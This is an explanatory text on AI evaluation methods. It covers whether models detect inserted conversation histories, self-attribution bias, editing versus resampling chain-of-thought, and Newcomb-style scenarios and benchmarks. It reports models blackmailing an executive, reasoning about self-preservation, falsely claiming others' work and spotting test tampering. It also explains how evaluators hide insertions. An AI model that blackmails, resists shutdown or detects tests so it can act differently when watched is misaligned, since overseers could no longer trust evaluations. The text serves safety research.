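Imitating the tested model's style can make insertions harder for it to detect. When the writer of the insertions had five of the tested model's genuine answers to imitate, Claude Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate for thinking insertions fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell, but by less.

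When asked to explain how it had detected an insertion in its thinking, Claude Opus 4.5 almost always cited the visible thinking block. Such explanations do not reliably identify the cause. The printed examples of genuine answers contain the same kind of block, yet the model accepted genuine answers as its own.

### Longer transcripts, successful work and hidden tags

Wang and colleagues tested whether models recognise their own work in realistic settings. They had six models produce harmless transcripts of programming tasks, other agentic tasks and ordinary chats, then asked models which transcripts were their own. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of its own transcripts that a model identifies as its own and the share of other models' transcripts that it says are not.

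The results depended on the setting and the wording of the question. With the basic question, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% on programming transcripts and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on programming and 74% on chats. When Claude Opus 4.5 was invited to reason first, its programming score fell to 52%, although reasoning had greatly helped it with the preference questions.

Success was a confound, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a programming transcript as their own if the solution worked. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 had a different bias and disowned nearly all the programming transcripts, including most of its own successful ones. An evaluator who tested it only on other models' transcripts would have concluded that it was excellent at detecting them.

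The other confound came from Inspect, the software that ran the evaluation. When it reloaded saved messages by GPT-5.2, it could add a tag containing an encoded message identifier, which was visible to the tested model but not to people reading the transcript in Inspect's viewer. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as evidence that it had not written the text. On about 100 chats, removing the tag changed the model's attribution rate by 24 percentage points. On the 47 programming transcripts, the rate changed by about 9 points in the other direction, which could be chance with so few transcripts.

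### Recognition without remarks

Models seldom raise the subject themselves. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 fixed conversations with text from various other sources. Fourteen models had to rate how likely it was that a given turn had been replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, giving a replaced turn a higher rating than an original one about 80% of the time. (The original turns came from public datasets, so this measures whether a model notices a mismatch, not whether it knows its own writing.)

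The researchers also had the models simply continue the conversations. Fewer than 1% of any model's continuations mentioned tampering, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mentioned it at all. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum post by four of the same researchers (Africa, Souly and colleagues), also found that the ability to detect tampering was inconsistent and rarely appeared in normal conversation.

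Recognition can change a model's behaviour without any remark from the model, so it may affect ordinary continuation tests more often than remarks indicate. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain models were about the next token as they read answers to the same 20 prompts. Each of five models was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading those of any other model. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which had not been trained as an assistant, showed no such difference.

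They also examined how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct detects a prefill. The user asks the model to think of a food, and the evaluator starts the model's answer with "Haggis is". When asked afterwards whether the opening was a prefill, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across five such topics. The researchers then replaced the model's stored activations for the user's request with those from the request "Describe haggis", but left the answer unchanged. The probability fell to 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the others.

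The model thus appears to compare the answer with what it was going to write. The replacement still worked when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, so the model seems to make this comparison only when it has to report on the answer. This could explain why models that can detect a prefill rarely mention one.

The prefill also made the model less certain about the rest of its answer when the opening did not match the topic it would have chosen, and this effect did not depend on the comparison. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that behaviour after a prefill differs from natural behaviour. A model that answers "me" may therefore still act differently from one that wrote the text itself. They tested prefills on only one model with simple prompts, and do not know how large the effect is in long agentic tasks.

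### Leniency towards its own actions

If a model takes an inserted action for its own, it may also judge the action differently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same action in two formats. The action appeared either in a user's message in a new conversation, which was the baseline, or in the model's own turn, where the model rated it in that turn or the next. Models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn, which the researchers call self-attribution bias. In one setting, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve a code change containing a security flaw.

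Telling the model, in the baseline format, that it had written the code had little effect. The bias came from the position of the text in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had generated the action itself. For code, the bias was often weak or absent when another model had written it.

One comparison used programs that GPT-5 had written. In the baseline format, GPT-5 rated a correct program above an incorrect one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the program appeared in GPT-5's previous turn, mainly because it overrated incorrect programs. Claude Sonnet 4 still achieved 99% when the same programs appeared in its previous turn. Because the judges are different models, this comparison alone doesn't prove that authorship matters, but tests with other pairs of models showed the same pattern.

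The finding suggests that continuation tests make models look safer than they are. A model may recognise a harmful step as harmful when the evaluator wrote it but not when it took the step itself, so it would stop more often in the test than in a real case. However, Khullar and colleagues measured ratings, and a model that rates a step too leniently won't necessarily take the next one. The leniency also appeared with some actions that the model hadn't produced, especially in tests where it operated a computer, so using inserted actions doesn't always avoid the problem.

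### Checks for an inserted history

The evaluator first needs controls, which means also asking the detection question about three kinds of harmless history: genuine ones by the tested model, inserted ones that match what the model would have done, and inserted ones that do not. The same software should process both these and the harmful histories. Suppose the model classifies 5% of the genuine harmless histories as inserted, along with 30% of the inserted harmless ones that match its behaviour and 85% of the harmful ones. The 25 points between the first two figures come from cues such as style and format. The remaining 55 points may come from the harmful content alone, since the model might also classify a harmful history as inserted if it had produced that history itself.

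To remove formatting traces, the evaluator must read the raw requests that reach the model, since Inspect's viewer did not show the hidden tag. The evaluator should compare genuine and inserted histories for leftover identifiers, differences in how tool calls are written, and missing reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that only 23 of 75 combinations of model and provider reliably continued an unfinished turn. Inserting a complete earlier turn avoids this problem, and Claude Opus 4.5 detected this kind of insertion least often.

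To match the style, the evaluator can have the tested model write the inserted turns, with some of its genuine answers as examples. Telling a model to imitate another model's style is not enough, since several models in the experiment with fixed conversations found such imitations slightly more suspicious than ordinary replacements. The best source is a genuine case of misconduct by the tested model, if importance sampling or splitting has found one. The evaluator can cut the history of that case at several points and sample many continuations from each, although a single case represents only one way of misbehaving.

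The evaluator should then report detection and resistance separately, along with the number of runs in each combination of the two. The detection question should come after the continuation, because asking it earlier can change the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues warned Claude Opus 4.5 in advance about possible insertions, its resistance to opposing insertions rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. It also changed its position more often when the earlier turn was unaltered, in 12% of conversations rather than 1%.

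Varying the style also gives a rough estimate of how much recognition affects the result. Suppose a model disowns 80% of the harmful histories and continues 8% of them, but with better-matched style it disowns 20% and continues 30%. A straight line through these two points gives a continuation rate of about 37% when the model disowns none. This estimate assumes that style affects the behaviour only through recognition, and that the detection question captures the recognition that matters, which the work on uncertainty puts in doubt. If the continuation rate had stayed at 8%, recognition would be a much less likely explanation for the refusals.

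### Why keep the method

Prefilling a history is often the only practical way to observe what a model does after a rare lapse. The confound affects some results more than others. Recognising that a history is artificial mostly gives a model another reason to stop, so a high continuation rate is still a bad sign. A model that continues may have taken the scenario for fiction, but it has not shown that it reliably turns back from serious misconduct. The 24% of histories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued are therefore more informative than the 94% that GPT-5.2 did not continue.

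A clean result still rules out some kinds of misaligned model. Wang and colleagues point out that a misaligned model could pass consistently only if it reliably distinguished forged histories from real ones, objected to the forged ones, and never exposed its own real misconduct by mistake. The measured detection rates suggest that many models can't yet do this, although Claude Opus 4.5's 95% on thinking insertions shows that a model may come close when it has reason to look. Developers therefore need to repeat the detection test for each new model, and can't treat a rising pass rate as better alignment unless detection has stayed about the same.

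In some uses, the model will continue a history that another model wrote. A company may switch models in the middle of a long task, or one agent may take over another's unfinished work. The new model then has the same cues as in the test, and if they lead it to stop the misconduct there, they will also do so in use. To test for these cases, the evaluator should keep the other model's style and formatting.

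## Editing a model's reasoning or resampling it

A continuation test measures what a model does after a bad action. To find out why a model acts as it does, an evaluator can intervene earlier, in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. In the blackmail scenario, for example, a model may write that its survival comes first, then threaten the executive. That sentence may have led to the threat, or the model may have threatened him anyway. To tell which, the evaluator needs to know whether the model would have chosen differently if it had reasoned differently.

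### Inserting mistakes

An early method was to damage the reasoning and see whether the answer changed. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the tested model continued from there. In one example, the original reasoning took 24% of 30% and reached the correct answer, 7.2%. When the other model changed 24% to 20%, the tested model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

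The answer changed in roughly 52% of cases on algebra problems and 7% on easy science questions, averaged over where the mistake was placed. Lanham and colleagues took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model's answer was fixed before it wrote the reasoning. In other tests, they cut the reasoning short, reworded it or replaced it with dots.

They warned that none of these tests is conclusive, but later work has turned the idea into a score. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives the rule for the test with dots, which counts reasoning as faithful if replacing it changes the answer and as unfaithful otherwise. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which compares languages, still uses all four tests.

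However, an answer can stay the same because the model corrected the mistake. Suppose the model in the example had written "wait, it was 24%, not 20%" and chosen 7.2% after all. The test would have counted this as ignoring the reasoning, although the model had to use the reasoning to correct it. The inserted text also has to be a real mistake, and Lanham and colleagues estimate that at least 80% of the insertions were plausible mistakes.

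### Letting the model write the alternative

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, propose having the tested model write the replacement itself, so that the new text is on-policy. To find out what a moment of doubt would have changed, the evaluator

1. cuts the reasoning off at a chosen point;
2. samples many possible next sentences from the model;
3. keeps those that express doubt;
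4. lets the model continue from each of them to a decision.

The same procedure can measure how much an existing sentence mattered. The evaluator cuts the reasoning just before the sentence Sᵢ, resamples, and keeps the runs in which the new sentence Tᵢ has a different meaning. The importance of Sᵢ is then

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

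where A is the outcome when the sentence stays in place and A′ the outcome after the replacement. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are identical. If the model blackmails in 60% of runs with the sentence and 30% without it, and only these two outcomes matter, the importance is about 0.18.

This differs from counting how often a sentence precedes a given decision. Macar and colleagues also had a small model decide whether to interview job applicants. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had only a tiny causal effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

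### Blackmail and whistleblowing

To compare the two methods, Macar and colleagues tried to deter models from blackmail, and from exposing the executive in a related whistleblowing scenario. They inserted sentences of six kinds, including doubt, ethical concerns and alternative plans. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, or came from the reasoning of another model or of the same model in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, they sampled from the model at the point of insertion and used a numerical measure of similarity to select sentences with the intended meaning.

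Most off-policy insertions hardly changed how often the models blackmailed or exposed the executive. Resampled insertions had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The researchers chose the positions where the original sentences had mattered most, but they found a similar pattern at random positions.

They also classified the text immediately after each insertion by whether the model continued as before, acknowledged the new sentence but kept its plan, or changed its plan.

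| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

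In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as other inserted sentences. Mostly, though, they just acknowledged the resampled sentences more often, and the share of changed plans rose by only about three to five percentage points. These local effects cannot explain the much larger difference in outcomes. A changed plan also isn't necessarily a better one. After a handwritten question about whether this was the right approach, one model switched from a plan involving the executive's passcode to one that used his affair to get him removed. The classification also covers only 128 characters after the insertion, too few to show whether the model later returned to its old plan.

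### Resilience and self-preservation

A model may repeat an idea soon after the evaluator removes it. Macar and colleagues measure this as resilience. They remove a sentence, resample from that point, and search the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they cut the text there and resample again. The resilience of the sentence is the number of rounds its content survives. A second version of the importance measure uses only the runs in which the content never returns.

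They applied both measures to four reasoning models, starting with 20 chains of thought per model that had ended in blackmail. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in every model and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a shift of two to four percentage points if there were two equally likely outcomes. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail were more important.

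The measure partly produces the result for plans, because it selects runs by what the model wrote later. Suppose 40% of the resampled runs end in blackmail and each of these contains a sentence planning it. The runs without such a sentence contain no blackmail, so planning would look decisive even if the removed sentence had no effect. If runs that end in blackmail also mention survival more often, this selection would exaggerate the importance of self-preservation too, which makes the low figure for self-preservation more convincing. Inserting statements of self-preservation, whether handwritten or resampled, had almost no effect either.

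However, the finding is about sentences in the model's reasoning, and a motive can affect what the model does without being written down. Even if the model never writes that it wants to survive, the emails still include the company's plan to wipe it at five o'clock. An evaluator could test the motive by removing the threat from the emails. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether current models act to preserve themselves.

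### Why resampled sentences might work better

If an evaluator typed a resampled sentence by hand at the same point, the model would receive the same text and continue with the same probabilities. The advantage of resampling must therefore come from the wording and content of the sentences it produces.

One possible reason is that the model's own sentences fit the reasoning better. Another is that they contain more than the idea being tested. Suppose that 60% of runs without ethical doubts end in blackmail. Half of the sampled sentences that express such doubts only ask whether the plan is ethical, and 38% of the runs that continue from them end in blackmail. The other half also propose writing to the board instead, and the rate after them is 2%. The average is 20%, so an evaluator who resampled would find that doubt reduces blackmail by 40 percentage points. An evaluator who inserted only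 the question would find a reduction of 22 points. The other 18 points come from the proposal that accompanies half of the doubts.

The selection can also include sentences that don't belong. One of the resampled sentences in the group about consequences was "Is there an action required for that?", which was about whether an email needed a reply. An evaluator should read a sample of the selected sentences and sort them by what else they contain. Another useful control is to rewrite the selected sentences by hand, keeping every claim, and check whether the effect remains.

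Macar and colleagues tested whether being probable is enough to make an inserted sentence effective. They had an AI agent write insertions with access to the model's token probabilities, and these were still less effective than resampled sentences. Probability alone is therefore unlikely to explain why resampled sentences work better, but it remains unclear how much of the difference is due to fit and how much to additional content.

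Resampling takes a lot of compute when the desired thought is rare, because getting a thought with probability p takes 1/p samples on average, just as visiting a rare scenario does. If p is 2%, collecting a hundred usable sentences takes about 5,000 samples, which may be practical because each sample can stop after one sentence. A similar problem arises when the earlier reasoning almost determines the next sentence, so nearly every sample repeats the original. *Thought Anchors* (2025) calls this overdetermination. Resampling also fails if the model has no chance of generating the thought.

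### When foreign text has a large effect

On mathematics problems, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten insertions were more likely than resampled ones to have a local effect, the opposite of the result in the blackmail scenario. Only 9.2% of handwritten insertions had no local effect, compared with 32.3% of resampled ones. The resampled sentences still scored slightly higher on average for the size of the local effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does.

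Copying longer passages of reasoning into a new prompt can also carry over the influence of the original prompt. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favours a certain wrong answer. They took 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied their opening sentences into prompts without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so testing one sentence at a time could easily have missed it.

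Editing a robot policy's reasoning can change its physical actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) studies a policy that receives an instruction, writes out its reasoning and then moves a simulated robot. Replacing the reasoning with a correct version raised the policy's success rate by 47.8 percentage points when the instruction named the wrong object, but the same kind of edit lowered it by 20.8 points when the instruction was right.

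Inserted text can override the user's request. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers inserted false statements about what the user had asked for, and the models wrote about the inserted topic with no sign of conflict. When warned, the models discussed the conflict but still wrote about the inserted topic. One model reasoned that the user had probably wanted blockchain and written mitochondria by mistake, then wrote about mitochondria anyway. These insertions specified the model's task, whereas a sentence such as "But I'm not sure" gives it little to act on.

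Informal experiments on steering models had almost the opposite result from the blackmail comparison. Inserting prewritten text at random points in the reasoning generally worked best, including against blackmail by DeepSeek R1, and resampling did little. But resampling here meant regenerating a passage until words such as "leverage" disappeared, so the model could state the same plan in other words. Macar and colleagues instead selected sentences with an opposing meaning. The inserted text could also appear several times in one run, so the model had less chance to return to its original course.

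### Do models notice the edits?

A model may recognise handwritten edits and suspect a test, as it may with inserted turns. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open reasoning models on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. They modified half of the chains of thought and told the models that this might have happened. The models' accuracy at detecting changes was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference was often not statistically significant. In preliminary tests without the warning, they did no better than guessing. They were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's.

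Detection depended on the kind of edit. When the researchers told the models that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, the models found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of the general knowledge questions. They found a paraphrased or deleted step in less than 10%. Napa and colleagues also describe earlier informal work in which models rarely flagged edits, but did so more often when the edits contradicted instructions or affected decisions. Sentences meant to stop blackmail are edits of this kind, so the low detection rates on exam questions may not apply to them.

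An edit can fail even if the model doesn't detect it. Written reasoning often contains false starts, and a model can drop an inserted doubt just as it drops its own. The low detection rates therefore reduce the worry that models suspect a test, but an unchanged decision is still hard to interpret. Napa and colleagues also expect closed models to be the best at detecting edits, but they could not test this because outsiders cannot insert text into those models' private reasoning. Resampling from the middle of the reasoning requires the same access, so outside evaluators can't use either method on closed models.

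### Choosing between the two methods

Resampling is better than editing when the evaluator wants to know whether the model would have decided differently had it thought of something by itself. A pilot of 300 samples from the chosen point in the reasoning is usually enough to tell whether resampling is practical. If none expresses the thought, the 3/N rule gives an upper 95% bound of 1% on its probability, and collecting a hundred usable sentences would probably take more than 10,000 samples. The evaluator should report the thought's probability along with its effect on the decision, because a thought that would prevent blackmail but hardly ever occurs explains little of the model's ordinary behaviour.

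If the text would come from someone other than the model, such as an operator steering it or an attacker, the evaluator should insert the text that person would use, at the points where they could insert it. Using the model's own sentences would not test how it responds to that person's text.

Insertion is also the only option when the model never produces the thought, or produces it too rarely to sample. The evaluator should try several wordings and, in separate runs, insert neutral sentences of the same length to measure the effect of the interruption. If the inserted thought changes the decision much more often than the neutral sentences do, the decision is sensitive to that text. If it doesn't, the thought may still matter, since the model may have ignored a sentence that did not fit the surrounding reasoning.

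## Scenarios whose premise depends on the choice being tested

An evaluator can place a car 40 metres from a stationary lorry regardless of what the car will do next. A policy-dependent scenario is harder to construct because the evaluator can't freely decide what a predictor of the system's choice has predicted.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The small one visibly contains $1,000, and the large one is closed and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the large box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record has put the million in the large box only if it expected the agent to one-box.

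In the transparent version, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives the predictor's rule for this version: the large box contains the million if and only if the predictor expected the agent to one-box on seeing it full. The rule has to specify the full box because the agent's choice may depend on what it sees. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, points out that an agent could take both boxes when the large one is full and only the large one when it is empty. A predictor that tried to fill the box only for one-boxers would then be wrong whether it filled the box or left it empty.

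### Four policies and three designs

A policy for the transparent version specifies one choice for a full box and one for an empty box, so there are four deterministic policies. The table shows each policy's average earnings under three designs.

| If full | If empty | Perfect predictor | Each state half the time | Predictor right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $990,000 |
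| Take one | Take both | $1,000,000 | $500,500 | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take one | $0 | $500,500 | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $501,000 | $11,000 |

With a perfect predictor, an agent that would one-box on a full box always finds it full, while an agent that would take both always finds it empty and leaves with at most $1,000.

The middle design is a benchmark that shows every policy a full box in half of the runs and an empty one in the other half. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either state, so the agent that always takes both earns the most. In effect, the benchmark replaces the predictor with a coin toss. With an actual predictor that is right more than about 50.03% of the time, an agent that takes one box when it sees a full one and both when it sees an empty one earns more than an agent that always takes both.

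The same mistake is possible with real systems. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, imagine an experiment in which a driverless car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it picked, so they treat it the same either way, and the careful style probably does better. But once many careful cars are on the road and people know they are careful, drivers may cut in front of them more often. The experiment does not measure how well a car does when it is known to be careful.

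With 99% accuracy, both states occur under every policy. An agent that always takes both boxes averages 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The designs also differ in which choices they reveal. A perfect predictor never shows an empty box to an agent that one-boxes on a full one, so the evaluator cannot distinguish the top two policies. Similarly, if no firm enters a market, nobody learns how the incumbent would respond to entry. The predictor also never shows a full box to an agent that would take both, so the evaluator has to trust the predictor and infer from the empty box what that agent would have done with a full one. Arbital remarks that the predictor's record covers only people who saw a full box. Some people who saw an empty box were indignant, but the article suggests they were probably wrong about what they would have done.

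With a predictor that is 99% accurate, the missing choices occasionally occur, but earnings are a poor way to detect them. The top two policies differ by $10 on average, but the standard deviation of a single run's earnings is about $99,500. The $10 difference would reach two standard errors only after about 800 million runs of each policy. Recording the choices takes far fewer runs, since about ten in every 1,000 include an empty box.

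The half-and-half benchmark reveals both choices at once, but the two mixed policies have the same average payoff, $500,500. With a perfect predictor, one would earn $1,000,000 and the other nothing.

The evaluator can keep this benchmark's data and discard its totals. Let q be the measured probability that the system one-boxes on a full box, and r the probability that it takes both when the large box is empty. Suppose the predictor observes one sample of the system's choice on a full box and reads it correctly with probability p. The probability f of a full box and the expected earnings E are then

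$$f=pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

$$E=f\,(1{,}001{,}000-1{,}000\,q)+(1-f)\,1{,}000\,r$$

If q is 0.8, r is 0.95 and p is 0.99, the box is full 79.4% of the time and the system earns about $794,000 on average. Averaging the benchmark's payoffs would give about $500,600. This calculation assumes the system treats a box filled by the evaluator the same way as one filled by the predictor.

### Should the agent leave the $1,000 behind?

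An agent that would take both boxes hardly ever sees the $1,000,000 box full. If the predictor were infallible, the agent would never see this, and seeing it would contradict the premise. Arbital therefore stipulates that the predictor can be wrong, so that nobody has to reason from an impossible observation. The main decision theories disagree about whether an agent that sees both boxes full should take all $1,001,000.

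Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. The predictor has already filled the large box, so the agent's choice can't empty it, and taking both boxes gains an extra $1,000. The same argument supports two-boxing in the original problem, where the large box is closed. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) defends two-boxing with Newcomb problems that people could actually set up. These problems are feasible because the argument for one-boxing only needs a predictor accurate enough to give one-boxing the higher expected payoff, not a near-perfect one. The paper argues that two-boxing is still rational in such cases, using an impersonal version of the problem meant to connect it to the causal judgements people make in everyday decisions.

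Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. When the large box is closed, taking only that box is good news because it is evidence that the box contains a million. When the box is transparent, the agent has already seen the million, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents. If it imagines taking both boxes, it concludes that the predictor has made a mistake, not that the large box is empty. It therefore takes both, and because the predictor usually foresees this, the agent seldom finds the large box full.

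Updateless theories evaluate whole policies as if the agent hadn't yet looked at the boxes. On that basis, one-boxing when the box is full is worth $990,010 and taking both is worth $11,000, so the agent takes only the full box even though it can see the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reach the same conclusion in *Functional Decision Theory*, where the agent chooses the output of its decision procedure, which the predictor has also worked out.

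Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that most people consider two-boxing rational here. They argue for one-boxing partly on the grounds that causal and evidential agents would both commit themselves to it if they knew in advance that they would face this problem. They also compare the problem to Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at predicting people will take him to town only if he will pay once he gets there. Once he is in town he is safe, so paying gains him nothing, just as one-boxing gains nothing once the box is visibly full. Many people nevertheless feel that he should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that intuitions differ because people picture leaving money behind in one case and dying in the desert in the other, and perhaps because the hitchhiker seems to have a moral debt.

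A defender of two-boxing can accept that the commitment would be worth making and still deny that an agent that never made it should act as if it had. On this view, the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose irrationally. Defenders of one-boxing reply that an agent that predictably ends up with $1,000 while others get a million has a poor claim to be the rational one. The two sides disagree about the standard for judging a choice, and observing what a system chooses doesn't settle that disagreement.

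### What a test can score without taking sides

Under all three positions, an agent that sees an empty box should take both boxes. The predictor's rule concerns only what the agent would do on seeing a full one, so taking the empty box alone gives up $1,000 and gains nothing. An evaluator can count that choice as a mistake.

They also agree on the payoffs. Causal decision theorists accept that agents who take both boxes leave with less on average, and updateless theorists accept that when the box is full, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking one. An evaluator can therefore avoid taking a side by reporting how often a system takes only the full box and how much its policy would earn with a given predictor, rather than marking one choice as correct.

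The evaluator can measure earnings directly only by letting the policy determine whether the box is full. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) does this for simple artificial agents, which play the transparent version against a predictor of accuracy p and are ranked by what they earn. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes a more general design in which the environment simulates the agent and responds to what it would do. An evaluator testing a language model could show one copy a full box, record its choice, fill the real box or leave it empty accordingly, and show another copy the result.

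The evaluator must then describe the predictor truthfully in the prompt. If a model one-boxes 80% of the time when the box is full, choosing independently at random each time, even a perfect copy of the model predicts correctly in only 80% of those runs, so it would be false to state 99% accuracy. The evaluator can either state the real figure or have the model always pick its most probable answer.

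Using a copy also changes what causal decision theory recommends. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the*, ex ante *optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, discuss an agent that suspects it may be the predictor's simulation. In the original problem, if the agent considers this as likely as not, one-boxing is better by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

because a simulated agent's choice really does cause the predictor to fill the box. (This assumes that a simulated agent wants the real one to be paid.) A copy that sees a full box in the test described above is in the same position. If the model one-boxes, it may be following an updateless theory, or a causal theory together with the belief that it could be the copy. A predictor that relied on the model's past answers would give a causal agent no such reason to one-box.

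### What learners settle on

Training a system on such problems doesn't necessarily teach it the policy that earns the most reward. Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which, like the Amidar agent, choose actions by their estimated reward. In the study's environments, the reward can depend on the learner's action probabilities as well as on the action it takes.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has a closed box that may contain 10 and a visible box that contains 5. The predictor fills the closed box with the same probability q with which the learner one-boxes. One-boxing then pays 10q on average and two-boxing pays 10q + 5. The average reward of the whole policy is

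$$q\cdot 10q+(1-q)(10q+5)=5+5q$$

A learner that always one-boxes therefore earns 10, and one that always two-boxes earns 5. But whatever q is, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing, so a learner that tries both actions comes to two-box more often, and the predictor then fills the box less often.

Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given how the environment responds to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing meets this condition. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's reward estimates become accurate, and it comes to choose the actions with the highest estimates, any policy it settles on must be strongly ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting. Otherwise the learner would eventually find that another action was better and change its policy.

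Without enough exploration, a policy only has to be weakly ratifiable, which means that all the actions it takes have the same expected reward, regardless of the rewards for actions it doesn't take. Any policy that always takes the same action, such as one-boxing, meets this condition, so a learner that stopped trying two-boxing early enough could go on one-boxing indefinitely.

Some learners never settle on one policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts which of two cities a person will be in and goes there. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, but a learner that nearly always takes the action it ranks highest can't do that, so it keeps switching between cities. A test of such a learner shows only which action it ranked highest at that point in training.

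If the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the learner can't randomise unpredictably, Bell and colleagues note that the original problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. One-boxing is then reliably followed by the larger reward, so a value-based learner can learn it. Such a predictor wouldn't help in the transparent version, because whenever the box is visibly full, taking both pays $1,000 more. A value-based learner would learn to take both, and full boxes would become rare.

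One possible remedy is to evaluate policies instead of single actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result across a set of hypotheses about its environment. They report that it finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. The agent is a proof of concept for very small problems, unlike the networks that drive cars or write text.

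### DTBench

The main test for language models in this area is DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark), described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026). Its 407 multiple-choice capability questions are about agents that face accurate predictions of their behaviour or interact with near-copies of themselves. Oesterheld wrote most of these questions, and Cooper checked every answer. Another 130 questions are about attitudes, such as whether to one-box in Newcomb's problem.

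Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes benchmark results, scores only the capability questions, because the attitude questions have no objectively correct answers. Random guessing would score 40%. Claude Fable 5 scored 98% in results published in August 2026, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between similar models, includes a capability question from a Newcomb-like set that asks whether Alice, who is about to face the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, should buy and wear a sleep mask. The answer depends on how Alice makes decisions. An evidential Alice would take both boxes if she saw a full one, but would one-box if she couldn't see. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and predicts what she will do while wearing the mask, wearing it raises her expected earnings from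 $11,000 to $990,000. A causal Alice takes both boxes with or without the mask, and an updateless Alice doesn't need it.

A question of this kind can have a correct answer because it asks what follows from a given way of deciding. It also avoids telling the tested model that it sees a full box. If a prompt does tell the model this, whoever wrote the prompt filled the box, and the model's answer had no influence on whether it was full.

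Attitude scores also need care because a model's share of "evidential" answers does not measure how often it would one-box. One way of scoring the 130 questions sorts answers into those that agree with evidential theory only, causal theory only, both or neither. When the box is visibly full, taking both boxes would count as agreeing with both theories, and one-boxing would count as agreeing with neither, although updateless theories recommend it.

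Some answers also match a decision theory for unrelated reasons. In one attitude question, a coding assistant notices that its user's program will produce an agent that acts as causal decision theory recommends. The question is whether the assistant must warn the user. "No" counts as the causal answer, but a model may answer "no" on the grounds that the assistant has no duty to comment.

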